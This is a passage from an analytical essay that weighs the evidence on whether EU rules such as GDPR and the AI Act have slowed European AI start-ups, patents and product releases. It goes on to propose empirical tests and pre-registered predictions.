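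Both results could be right, because an established company such as Siemens can file more patents in a year when fewer people start companies. But neither is strong evidence about the Act.

### New AI companies since 2021

The thesis used Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. Its difference-in-differences estimate showed a significant decline in the EU, which held up in several checks, including one that added the rest of the world. GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect. The AI Act was still a proposal throughout the period, so the thesis attributes the decline to uncertainty and the compliance costs founders expected.

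The main difficulty is that the last 13 months of the data coincide with the generative AI boom that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reviews work by Marchesi and Tang, who estimate that ChatGPT's release raised the number of new companies by more than 10 percent in the industries where AI helps founders most. Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas found that American applications to start AI businesses jumped in 2023.

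America had most of the leading developers and far more venture capital, so its boom was probably larger than Europe's. That difference would make the Act look more harmful than it was. The size of the gap is hard to estimate, since Bena, Bian and Giannetti found that generative AI also led people to start companies outside the established venture capital hubs.

The database could create a decline by itself. Crunchbase often adds a company only after it has raised money or attracted attention, so recent start-ups are under-represented. Suppose that founders start 100 companies a year in each region and that Crunchbase eventually lists 90 of them. If it has so far listed 80 of the newest American companies but only 60 of the newest European ones, the estimated effect is

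(60 − 90) − (80 − 90) = −20 start-ups,

although nothing has changed. European start-ups raise less money, so they may well take longer to appear.

Researchers could reduce both problems by ending the data in November 2022 and by counting only companies that Crunchbase listed within a year of their founding, much as Janßen and colleagues did with apps. A decline that remained after both changes would be much better evidence against the Act.

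Even then, the cause might be uncertainty about the rules rather than the rules themselves. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* argues that the evidence of harm is stronger for unclear rules than for regulation as such. If so, start-ups should recover once the Act's requirements are clear, but repeated changes to its schedule could delay that recovery.

### Patents after GDPR and the AI Act

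Tomić and Dragičević used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study GDPR, the AI Act and the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme). For each, they counted patents in the technology it should affect most, then counted only the "high quality" patents, which had applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three.

| Policy and technology | Years compared | EU growth, all patents | US growth, all patents | EU growth, high quality | US growth, high quality |
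|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: computer security and cryptography | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 23% | 47% | 71% | 44% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | 20% | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| AI Act: core AI methods | 2016–20 and 2021 | 98% | 79% | 127% | 105% |

The AI result covers only 2021. The Commission proposed the Act that April, and much of the research behind that year's patents must have been done earlier. Comparing 2021 with the average of the previous five years can also make steady growth look sudden. If patents had grown by a steady 28 percent a year since 2016, the 2021 figure would be about 98 percent above that average, which matches the increase Europe recorded. The result therefore can't show whether anything changed when the Commission proposed the Act.

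Patents are also a poor measure of progress in frontier AI, because a developer can keep its training methods secret instead of patenting them. While Europe was ahead in patent growth, American companies were building the models that led to ChatGPT.

For GDPR, the problem is the choice of technology to measure. A strict privacy law should increase demand for security and encryption, but it restricts companies that profit from personal data. GDPR could therefore lead to more security patents and still prevent a European Facebook.

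The quality filter, which puts Europe ahead after GDPR, is also flawed, because it measures collaboration across national borders and Europe has more of them. A patent by companies in Paris and Munich passes the filter, while one by companies in Boston and Seattle does not. If Europeans collaborated more across EU borders, their count of high-quality patents would rise faster than America's without any improvement in quality.

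Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic EU for the GDPR comparison, with 70 percent of the weight on the United States and 30 percent on Japan. After 2018, the real EU's privacy-technology share was 4.6 percentage points below the synthetic one's. To judge whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation for each of the 11 comparison countries as if it had adopted GDPR. The EU's result ranked third of the 12, for a p-value of 3/12, or 0.25. They rightly call this inconclusive, but with only 12 results to rank, the lowest possible p-value was 1/12, or 0.08, so the test could not have reached the usual 5 percent threshold however harmful GDPR was.

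Tomić and Dragičević emphasise that European patents did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three policies. That rules out only the most extreme claims, because a rule can slow growth without stopping it. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the rules from those of the subsidies that the EU introduced alongside the AI Act and the Green Deal.

### Where AI inventors live

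To test whether American companies capture European talent, Tomić and Dragičević compared the addresses of inventors and applicants on patent applications. In 2022, inventors living in Europe produced the equivalent of 77 AI patents for American applicants, while inventors living in America produced 98 for European applicants. They concluded that talent flows from America to Europe.

But a researcher who leaves Paris for a job in California gets a Californian address and counts as an American inventor. The figures therefore show how much companies rely on inventors abroad and leave out the people who moved, who are the ones relevant to a brain drain. Europe's advantage on this measure also fell from 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022.

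### How regulation came to explain 2 percent of the gap

In the paper's data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, regulatory stringency explains about 2 percent of the gap between European and American research spending.

Tomić and Dragičević first estimated how research spending, as a share of GDP, varies with six characteristics of a country: its high-tech share of industry, public research funding, capital-market fragmentation, venture capital, market integration and regulatory stringency. Each characteristic's coefficient is the difference in research spending that goes with a one-unit difference in that characteristic when the other five are equal.

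The standard version of this method, known as an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, then calculates how much of the gap each characteristic explains:

share = coefficient × (US average − EU average) / gap in research spending.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point on a stringency index is associated with research spending that is lower by 0.05 percent of GDP. If the EU scores 0.4 points higher than the United States and spends 1.1 percent of GDP less on research, regulation would account for (0.05 × 0.4) / 1.1, or about 1.8 percent, of the spending gap.

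The paper's actual estimate is 1.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7, so the data are compatible with regulation explaining nearly a tenth of the gap or slightly narrowing it. The other shares are 51 percent for capital-market fragmentation, 48 for industry composition, 34 for public research funding, 12 for venture capital and 8 for market integration. The six shares add up to about 155 percent, so they are not parts of a fixed total. Tomić and Dragičević attribute this to overlap between the factors.

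The coefficient on stringency is also slightly positive, meaning that stricter countries spent slightly more on research, other things equal. Regulation therefore accounts for a positive share of America's lead in the formula only if the United States is the stricter of the two. The coefficient is too imprecise for its sign to mean much, but the 2 percent probably doesn't measure damage done by strict European rules.

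The result also depends on what "regulation" means. The paper uses the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers areas such as state ownership, licensing and barriers to entry. These are mostly general business rules, so even an accurate estimate could be very weak evidence about the effects of GDPR or the AI Act.

Holding the other five characteristics fixed also hides any harm that regulation does through them, for example by deterring investors.

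Research spending and having a dominant firm are different outcomes. Israel and South Korea spend a larger share of GDP on research than the United States does, but neither has produced a worldwide leader in search or social networking. Dominant firms can also raise a country's research spending. The research budgets of Google and Meta count toward the American total, and Europe's figure is low partly because it lacks such firms.

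Tomić and Dragičević also say that the research gap widened gradually, from 0.82 percent of GDP in 2005 to 1.40 percent in 2023, without accelerating when any of the policies began. But their own averages suggest that nearly all of the widening came in the later years, since the gap was 0.80 in 2015–17 (2.78 − 1.98) and 1.22 in 2019–22 (3.41 − 2.19). This timing does not show that GDPR was the cause, because American technology companies were investing heavily in AI and cloud computing in those years.

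Data from digital services alone support their side better. Throughout 2010–2022, European companies in that sector spent between 15 and 18 percent as much on research as American ones, with no visible change in 2018, when GDPR took effect. If GDPR had greatly reduced digital research in Europe, that ratio should have fallen.

### Medical devices and business adoption

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined whether the Act's announcement affected healthcare. It found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals of AI medical devices or in patents over a six-year period. Average venture funding differed between EU and non-EU countries in the OECD's data, but this comparison was only descriptive.

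An early effect is unlikely to appear in medical devices. Their makers already needed approval under other laws, and *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, lists medical devices among the products whose AI Act duties start only in August 2028. A statistically insignificant result may also mean that the data were too noisy to reveal a modest effect.

*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, gives a much larger estimate. Ion compared AI adoption by businesses in France and Britain and estimated that the AI Act lowered French adoption by 35 percentage points in 2024. The estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.089).

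The estimated 35-point loss is also implausibly large and should carry almost no weight. Britain's statistical office found that 15 percent of British businesses used AI in September 2024, which is less than half the supposed loss. Ion took the adoption rates from a dataset that a data analyst compiled and posted on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. In those data, French adoption rose in 2024 while British adoption fell, and the estimated effect of the Act was positive until Ion added control variables. None of the Act's duties applied until February 2025.

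### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT provided a cleaner experiment because it was sudden and applied to only one country, so researchers could compare Italians with their neighbours. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

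Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, though they completed slightly fewer routine tasks. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

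The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported a brief fall in software releases. People who cite Italy's ChatGPT ban as proof of harm to programmers should check which version they are using.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found more harm. It tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. Losing ChatGPT lowered programmers' output by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. Novices' output fell most, which contradicts Kreitmeir and Raschky. Software projects take weeks, so four days may be too short to show the damage. But a four-month window leaves more time for unrelated events in one country to affect the result.

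Both groups measured the effect of losing one tool. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians used virtual private networks to get around the ban. Losing all AI tools would presumably have done more harm.

Investors seem to have reacted strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Washington University in St. Louis, where Bertomeu works, puts the average loss at 8.7 percent and says newer and smaller companies suffered more.

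A month without ChatGPT can hardly have cost that much by itself. If a company's shares are worth 20 times its yearly profit, a 9 percent fall equals almost two years of profit (0.09 × 20 = 1.8). Investors must have feared much longer restrictions, or something else must have hurt these companies in April. The published journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on a narrower effect. Italian financial analysts issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate.

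The Italian ban shows that taking an AI tool away from companies can hurt them, at least in some kinds of work. But this evidence is about companies that use AI. For an Italian developer of a rival chatbot, the ban removed the strongest competitor from its home market. The AI Act also doesn't ban general chatbots, so the Italian results are most relevant to products that are released late in Europe or not at all.

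### AI products that reach Europe late

According to Euronews (2026), GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, found that companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta delayed or withheld at least 11 percent of their model releases in the EU relative to the United States. In Britain the figure was 7 percent. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Europeans waited 71 days to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the web, and Meta delayed or withheld 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

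The British figure helps identify which rules matter, because Britain kept GDPR but did not adopt the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act. If the two markets are otherwise similar, rules that only the EU has explain about 4 of the 11 percentage points. GovAI also identifies data protection law as a leading cause.

Delays seem to be becoming less common. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports no delay for any publicly released model in the first five months of 2026, perhaps because companies had become better at compliance and regulators had explained how data protection law applies to language models. The decline is consistent with uncertainty having caused many of the earlier delays. GovAI adds that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, so European rules are no longer the only ones that restrict access.

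Delays to finished products have been longer than delays to models. Euronews (2025) said major technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after their US launch, though regulation does not explain every case. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp and Instagram arrived 18 months late, and that Google's AI summaries of search results arrived nine months late and in only eight member states.

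Some delays are partly a company's choice. In 2026 Apple withheld its Siri AI assistant from the EU because the Digital Markets Act would require it to give rival assistants the same access to its devices. Apple said this would endanger users' data. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* reports that Apple proposed to launch Siri AI immediately and open access through a safer intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission rejected the proposal. The launch could have gone ahead if either side had accepted the other's terms.

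Many European policymakers suspect that companies hold products back to make a political point, according to CEPA, while the companies say they are being prudent. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive a company has, and it might have both.

Late releases of American models clearly harm Europeans, particularly start-ups that build products on those models. They are weaker evidence that regulation explains why Europe has no leading AI company. A European developer such as Mistral could benefit from a delay, because it has one fewer competitor in its home market while an American model is unavailable.

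### What founders and investors report

Surveys let researchers ask people directly about effects they would otherwise have to infer from statistics. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) is an early example, produced by AI associations and start-up centres that wanted lawmakers to change the draft Act. It covered 113 AI start-ups in six EU countries. One question was "What impact do you foresee for your company", followed by how the company would respond to the obligations. Respondents could choose several answers.

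About half of respondents expected the Act to slow their AI development, roughly 12 percent considered moving abroad or giving up AI, and 16 percent expected to benefit. Considering a move is much easier than making one, and only a few percent of venture-backed European start-ups relocate.

Hub France IA also reports that 73 percent of surveyed investors expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive. Only about 15 investors took part, so this is roughly 11 people, and 40 percent of the investors had not looked at the Act beforehand.

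Other answers in the survey are more informative. A third of the start-ups thought the draft would class their main product as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would fall into that group. About half of those who answered the question on compliance costs gave figures between €160,000 and €330,000, in line with official estimates. One healthcare start-up said that GDPR had led it to cancel software for predicting hospitals' demand for blood. This answer deserves more weight than a forecast because it reports something that happened.

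By October 2025, the research firm TechnoMetrica had surveyed more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, Britain and the United States. The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, commissioned the survey. About a third of the European developers surveyed had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules. Sixty percent had not, according to Jones (2025) in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*.

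In the survey, 58 percent of European developers said regulation had delayed launches, but so did 44 percent of American developers, although the United States has no comparable AI law. The 14-point difference is a better guide to the effect of stricter rules than the 58 percent alone. It still cannot be used to estimate the effect of the AI Act, because the survey combined the EU with Britain, where the Act does not apply, and because the Act's duties for high-risk systems were not yet in force.

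The App Association also estimates that European rules cost each small technology company between $109,000 and $375,000 a year, mostly in savings it misses while waiting for AI models. To estimate the missed savings, the group multiplies typical operating expenses of $1.75 million by the share of companies that save money with AI (85 percent), the share that face delays (60 percent), the share of savings that depend on delayed models (50 percent) and the share of those savings that workarounds cannot recover (70 percent). This comes to 18 percent of expenses, or about $312,000 for a year's delay.

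The calculation leaves out how much AI saves. In the group's own survey, the median saving was 8.9 percent of costs. Including it reduces the loss from a year's delay to about $28,000 (312,000 × 0.089). The total then falls to between $38,000 and $90,000, most of which comes from an assumption about how much revenue companies lose when clients leave.

Founders usually know whether they dropped a feature or postponed a launch, and often why. They are much less able to say how their company would have done under different rules.

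Respondents have reasons to exaggerate. Some hope to influence the law, and it is more comfortable to blame a late product on regulation than on bad planning. A trade group's survey may also attract the companies with the most complaints. The App Association clearly has an interest in the answers, since its report argues against rules like the Digital Markets Act.

Surveys can also miss the burdens of regulation. A founder who expects strict rules may choose a safer product from the start, and would then truthfully report that the company never removed a feature. Companies may not want to admit that they are struggling to comply. People who abandoned an idea before founding a company, or who founded their company in America, never receive the questionnaire.

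## Evidence that could test the claim for AI regulation

Waiting to see whether Europe produces a dominant AI company would take many years and settle very little. If a rule halves the number of dominant firms a region can expect, from 1 to 0.5, the formula used earlier for GDPR and entry gives the region a 61 percent chance of producing none with the rule and a 37 percent chance without it. The likelihood ratio is exp(0.5) = 1.65, so seeing no dominant firm would raise the probability that the rule has this effect from 50 percent to only 62 percent.

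A ratio of 20 would raise that belief to 95 percent. That would take about six independent regions under the rule, all without a dominant firm (1.65⁶ ≈ 20). But even if the rule did halve the expected number of dominant firms, all six regions would lack one only 5 percent of the time. Usually some would have dominant firms, which would count as evidence against the harm. Reaching a ratio of 20 would therefore take about 20 regions on average, and the world does not have that many large, rich and independent ones.

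A change in the number of start-ups is much easier to detect than a change in the number of dominant firms. If 1,000 AI companies normally appear in a year, chance typically moves the number by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a fall of 100 would stand out. Useful tests therefore measure outcomes that regulation affects more directly, such as new companies, funding rounds, relocations, release dates and the training of new models.

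### High-risk products and similar products

The AI Act puts heavy duties on some uses of AI and few or none on others that need similar skills. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, for example, while software that only books their interviews generally isn't. If the duties hold companies back, makers of ranking software should lose ground to makers of booking software in Europe but not in the United States. If the duties matter little, the gap between the two should change about equally in both places.

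The closest existing data come from the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, which classified the products of 628 German AI start-ups. Five language models voted on each product's risk class, and legal experts reviewed the results. Of the 559 start-ups the institute could classify, 142 had at least one high-risk product, 147 had no high-risk product but at least one with transparency duties, and 270 had neither.

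The high-risk start-ups had raised more money on average than the low-risk ones, €7.2 million compared with €5.7 million. These figures cover everything each company had raised up to July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, so they are a useful baseline but can't be used to test the Act's effect.

The sample is also too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose that 30 percent of low-risk start-ups raise money over two years. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, the gap between the groups has to be at least

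2.8 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 142 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 270) ≈ 0.12,

so the high-risk figure would have to be 18 percent or lower. To detect a fall to 25 percent, researchers would need to classify about 3,700 start-ups in the same proportions, which probably means collecting data from several countries.

The main threat is that companies can influence their own classification. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act leaves part of the risk assessment to the companies that make or use a system. A company might remove a feature to avoid the high-risk class, and a researcher who classified its product afterwards would miss that response. Researchers should therefore classify products from descriptions written before the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* is open to researchers,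 but its classifications date from 2023 and don't account for an exemption in the final law.

Investors may also move money from one group to the other. In an early survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarises, nine of 15 venture capital firms said they would focus on low-risk AI. Each deal that moved would count twice in the gap between the groups, as diverted deals did in the GDPR studies. Researchers should therefore also report the change in each group.

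### The postponed duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed those duties, but most of the transparency duties started on time in August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Researchers can therefore compare companies that gained time with companies that did not.

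The best comparison group for companies whose high-risk duties were postponed is companies whose products have no duties under the Act. Companies with transparency duties are a worse choice because their obligations began just as the high-risk duties were postponed, so the comparison would mix the two changes. If the high-risk duties had been deterring investment, companies that gained time should raise more money and launch more products than before, relative to companies without duties. Otherwise, funding and launches should change similarly in both groups.

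Investors could have responded before July 2026, since the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. A study that dates the change from July 2026 would count any earlier response as part of the "before" period, so it should date the change from the proposal.

The new deadlines will allow another test. The duties will apply to stand-alone products such as hiring software from December 2027, but to AI built into medical devices only from August 2028. For those eight months, researchers can compare similar companies under different rules, provided nothing else affects hiring and healthcare differently.

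An exemption complicates any test around these dates. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early. Suppose they normally launch 100 high-risk products a quarter but bring 30 launches forward to beat the deadline. Launches would fall 46 percent, from 130 in one quarter to 70 in the next, even though the total for the two quarters had not changed.

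A careful study would therefore compare longer periods or leave out the months around the deadline. It should also count major updates to existing products. If companies avoid improving old products to keep their exemption, the law is slowing development, but a count of new products would not show it.

### Models and firms just below legal thresholds

Some AI laws apply only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If the duties are expensive, companies should cluster just below the threshold, as French firms do at 49 employees.

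| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Extra duties for general-purpose models, such as assessing serious risks | August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Basic duties; the heaviest apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
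| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | The same division between basic and heavier duties | January 2027 |

The law firm Davis Polk notes that California and New York both count the computing power used to adapt an existing model as well as to train it originally. New York adopted California's thresholds in changes the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The earlier version of New York's law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

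Researchers could use the abandoned $100 million threshold as a comparison, because it never took effect and companies had little reason to stay below it. If their spending clusters below it anyway, perhaps because managers like round budgets, then a cluster below a threshold that did take effect would be weaker evidence that the law caused the clustering.

People who think the AI Act is costly should predict an excess of models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations and a shortage just above, starting only after lawmakers chose that number, while those who think its duties cost little should predict a smooth distribution. But few models are large enough for this test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about two dozen models above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 models above 10²⁶, with a 90 percent range of 12 to 38.

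Suppose ten models fall close to a threshold and, without the law, each has a 60 percent chance of being below it. The expected split is six below and four above. If the law moves two of those four below the threshold, the split becomes eight and two. But even without the law, eight or more would fall below the threshold 17 percent of the time by chance. So even if the law changed half of the decisions it could affect, its effect would probably go undetected.

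The measurements are also poor. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most well-known commercial developers do not publish how much computing power they used. An outside estimate wrong by a factor of two could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that better algorithms and data let developers achieve the same capability with less computing power. A model could therefore fall below a threshold because its developer became more efficient, without any attempt to avoid the law.

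Even fewer companies are near the $500 million revenue threshold. A company that doubles its revenue every year would have to give up a lot of growth to stay below it, so it would probably accept the duties even if they were expensive. The absence of a cluster of companies just below the threshold would therefore not show that the duties are cheap.

The AI Act's size limits may offer a better test. The Omnibus extended some relief for small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees, to "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750. Parliament wanted to spare growing companies a sudden rise in compliance costs, according to Fudan University. If those costs discourage growth, any cluster of AI companies just below 250 employees should shrink, and one might form just below 750. The effect is likely to be small, because the relief mostly simplifies paperwork and, as White & Case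 notes, leaves many of the main requirements in place. Researchers would also have to compare AI companies with other companies, since many EU programmes and laws use the 250-employee limit.

### Where start-ups sell

Whether the AI Act applies to a company depends on where it sells, while the supply of local capital and the cost of dismissing workers depend mostly on where it is based. Researchers can therefore separate these explanations by grouping European and American start-ups by whether they sell mainly in Europe or America, then comparing the four groups.

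If the AI Act slows the growth of start-ups, the slowdown should be largest among those that sell mainly in Europe, wherever they are based, and especially for high-risk products. If yearly growth fell by 6 percentage points among start-ups that sell mainly in Europe, whether based in Berlin or Boston, and by 1 point among the rest, the cause would probably be the Act or something else about the European market. If growth instead fell by 6 points among all start-ups based in Europe, wherever they sold, local capital or labour law would be a better explanation.

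Young companies rarely publish sales by country, but researchers could estimate them from app downloads, website visits or customer lists. They should use figures from before April 2021, since a company might respond to the Act by looking for customers elsewhere. The main threat to the test is a change in European demand. A recession, for example, would also hurt every company that sells in Europe, although it should affect high-risk and low-risk products about equally.

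An International Monetary Fund working paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), used a related design, measuring how companies' share prices moved when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a larger presence in the EU with faster AI hiring earned higher returns, and the effect was stronger for high-risk AI. The paper's explanation is that experience with EU rules helps a company cope with new ones.

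This is the opposite of what one would expect if dependence on Europe were simply a handicap. But share prices exist only for listed companies, most of which are well established. Investors may have expected the Act to protect these companies from newcomers, in which case the same result would be bad news for start-ups. The paper also found that AI-expanding companies with a strong EU presence later earned a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors had less presence there, which fits that interpretation. Because the study compares companies with each other, it cannot show whether the proposal reduced the value of all of them.

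### Countries that adopt AI laws

Countries outside the EU are adopting AI laws at different times. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it puts extra duties on uses that can seriously affect people, such as hiring and healthcare, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Researchers could build a synthetic South Korea from countries without a comparable law, perhaps including Taiwan, Israel, Australia and Canada, and compare it with the real one on the number of new AI companies and their funding. If AI laws deter start-ups, South Korea should fall behind its synthetic version after 2026, and further behind once fines begin. If the laws have little effect, the two should stay close.

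Chance could easily produce a gap in one country. In the ranking test that Tomić and Dragičević used, even the largest gap has a p-value of 0.05 (1/20) only if there are 19 comparison countries, and few countries are similar enough to South Korea to serve as comparisons. South Korea's government is also funding domestic AI models, and its memory-chip makers are profiting from the worldwide AI boom. Both could hide harm caused by the law. Repeating the study in several countries that adopt laws in different years would help, because the same coincidence is unlikely to recur in all of them.

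A result from South Korea would still apply only partly to Europe. The Korean law is milder, and South Korean companies that sell in Europe already have to follow the AI Act, so the study would measure the effect of adding one AI law to another.

### Problems for every comparison

Companies respond to laws before the laws take effect. If the 2021 proposal cut the number of new AI companies from 100 to 80 a year, and the number stayed at 80 when the duties began, a comparison of the periods just before and after the duties began would find no effect. Researchers could test several dates, but five independent tests at the 5 percent threshold have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). They should therefore choose the dates, and decide how to correct for the number of tests, before looking at the data.

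As with GDPR, foreign companies are an imperfect comparison group, because the AI Act also applies to those that sell in the EU. Some may also follow it elsewhere, which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes as part of the "Brussels effect". If the Act reduced launches by 20 percent in Europe and 8 percent in America, comparing the two would show only a 12-point effect. Companies with no European customers make a better comparison group, though they may gain investment that Europe loses.

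Subsidies can mask the harm that regulation does. The EU launched its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, a few months before its rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* reports that the EU has announced 19 AI Factories, which give companies access to public supercomputers, and is planning much larger "gigafactories". If AI start-ups do well, researchers will have to work out how much of their success came from subsidised computing. Comparing companies that make high-risk products with those that make low-risk ones helps separate the effect of regulation from that of subsidies, as long as both groups receive similar support.

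The hardest problem is that AI keeps changing. Among the 111 generative AI start-ups in the German data, only 12 percent had high-risk duties, compared with 25 percent of the whole sample. If a country has 100 AI start-ups, 25 of them high-risk, and a boom adds 100 generative ones, 12 of them high-risk, the high-risk share falls from 25 to 18.5 percent even though the law has deterred nobody. Researchers should therefore compare products that use the same technology.

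### What deregulation can teach

Removing a rule could in principle reveal as much about its effect as introducing one. But the Digital Omnibus on AI mostly postponed duties without removing them, and companies still have to prepare for them. If European AI remains weak, critics of the Act can reasonably say that the relief was too small.

A recovery would be just as hard to interpret. GTAI's *Germany Sets New Six-Month Start-Up Record* (2026) reports that Germans founded 3,053 technology start-ups in the first half of 2026, 52 percent more than in the previous six months, and that 1,038 of them work on AI. The record came before the Omnibus entered into force. The proposed delay might explain the increase, but AI tools have also made it easier to start a company, and the total includes many start-ups outside AI.

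Suppose a European recovery after the Omnibus has a 50 percent chance if the rules were an important obstacle and a 40 percent chance if they were not, because the AI boom might lift Europe anyway. Someone who gave the regulatory explanation a 50 percent chance should then raise that to 56 percent after a recovery, or lower it to 45 percent after a continued lag, so neither result should change many minds.

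Companies may also respond less to the removal of a rule than to its introduction. A company that has already built a compliance system saves only the cost of running it, and a founder who moved to California in 2024 will not necessarily return. American companies could keep their lead long after the original reason for it disappears. A weak response to deregulation is therefore limited evidence that the rule did no harm when it began.

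The EU could learn more by planning the evaluation in advance. Bruegel criticises the Commission for proposing its Omnibus packages without impact assessments and recommends setting measurable indicators for each reform. Lawmakers could also introduce relief at different times for otherwise similar companies. The new relief for small mid-caps already allows a similar comparison, since companies with 700 employees qualify and those with 800 do not. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after July 2026, although there may be too few AI companies of that size for a precise estimate.

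Changes to GDPR would provide another test. The rest of the Digital Omnibus, which was still under negotiation in July 2026, might let companies treat some pseudonymised data (records with names and other direct identifiers replaced) as non-personal. If privacy law holds European companies back, those that depend on such data should benefit most. Meyers and de Streel reject both the idea that deregulation is a general cure and the idea that regulation naturally drives innovation, because a rule's effect depends on its design. A good result from loosening GDPR would therefore not show that the EU should loosen the AI Act.

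### Predictions to register in advance

Both sides could publish their predictions, data sources and methods before the results exist, so that neither could later pick the outcome that suits it. The cut-offs below are only examples, and both sides would need to agree to them.

| Outcome | Prediction if the rules do serious harm | Prediction if they do little |
|---|---|---|
| First funding rounds for EU start-ups with high-risk products, relative to similar low-risk ones, in the two years after December 2027 | A fall of at least 10 percent | A change of less than 5 percent |
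| High-risk product launches in the EU from 2027 to 2029, relative to the same products in America | A lasting fall | Early launches in late 2027, but no fall in the total |
| Relocation of high-risk start-ups out of the EU from 2027 to 2029 | At least twice the rate of similar low-risk start-ups | About the same rate |
| Growth of American start-ups that sell high-risk products mainly in Europe | A slowdown similar to that of European start-ups | No slowdown relative to low-risk products |
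| AI models released late or withheld in the EU between August 2026 and July 2027 | More than 10 percent | Less than 5 percent |

The release-date prediction can be tested first. GovAI found no delays to publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, but the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only that August. If delays return in the EU but not in Britain, which has no such law, the AI Act would be a likely cause.

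Registered predictions are most informative when the two sides disagree strongly. Suppose critics of the rules give a result an 80 percent chance and their opponents give it 20 percent. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 4, compared with 1.65 for a region without a dominant firm. Three such independent results would give a ratio of 64, while six regions without a dominant firm would give about 20.
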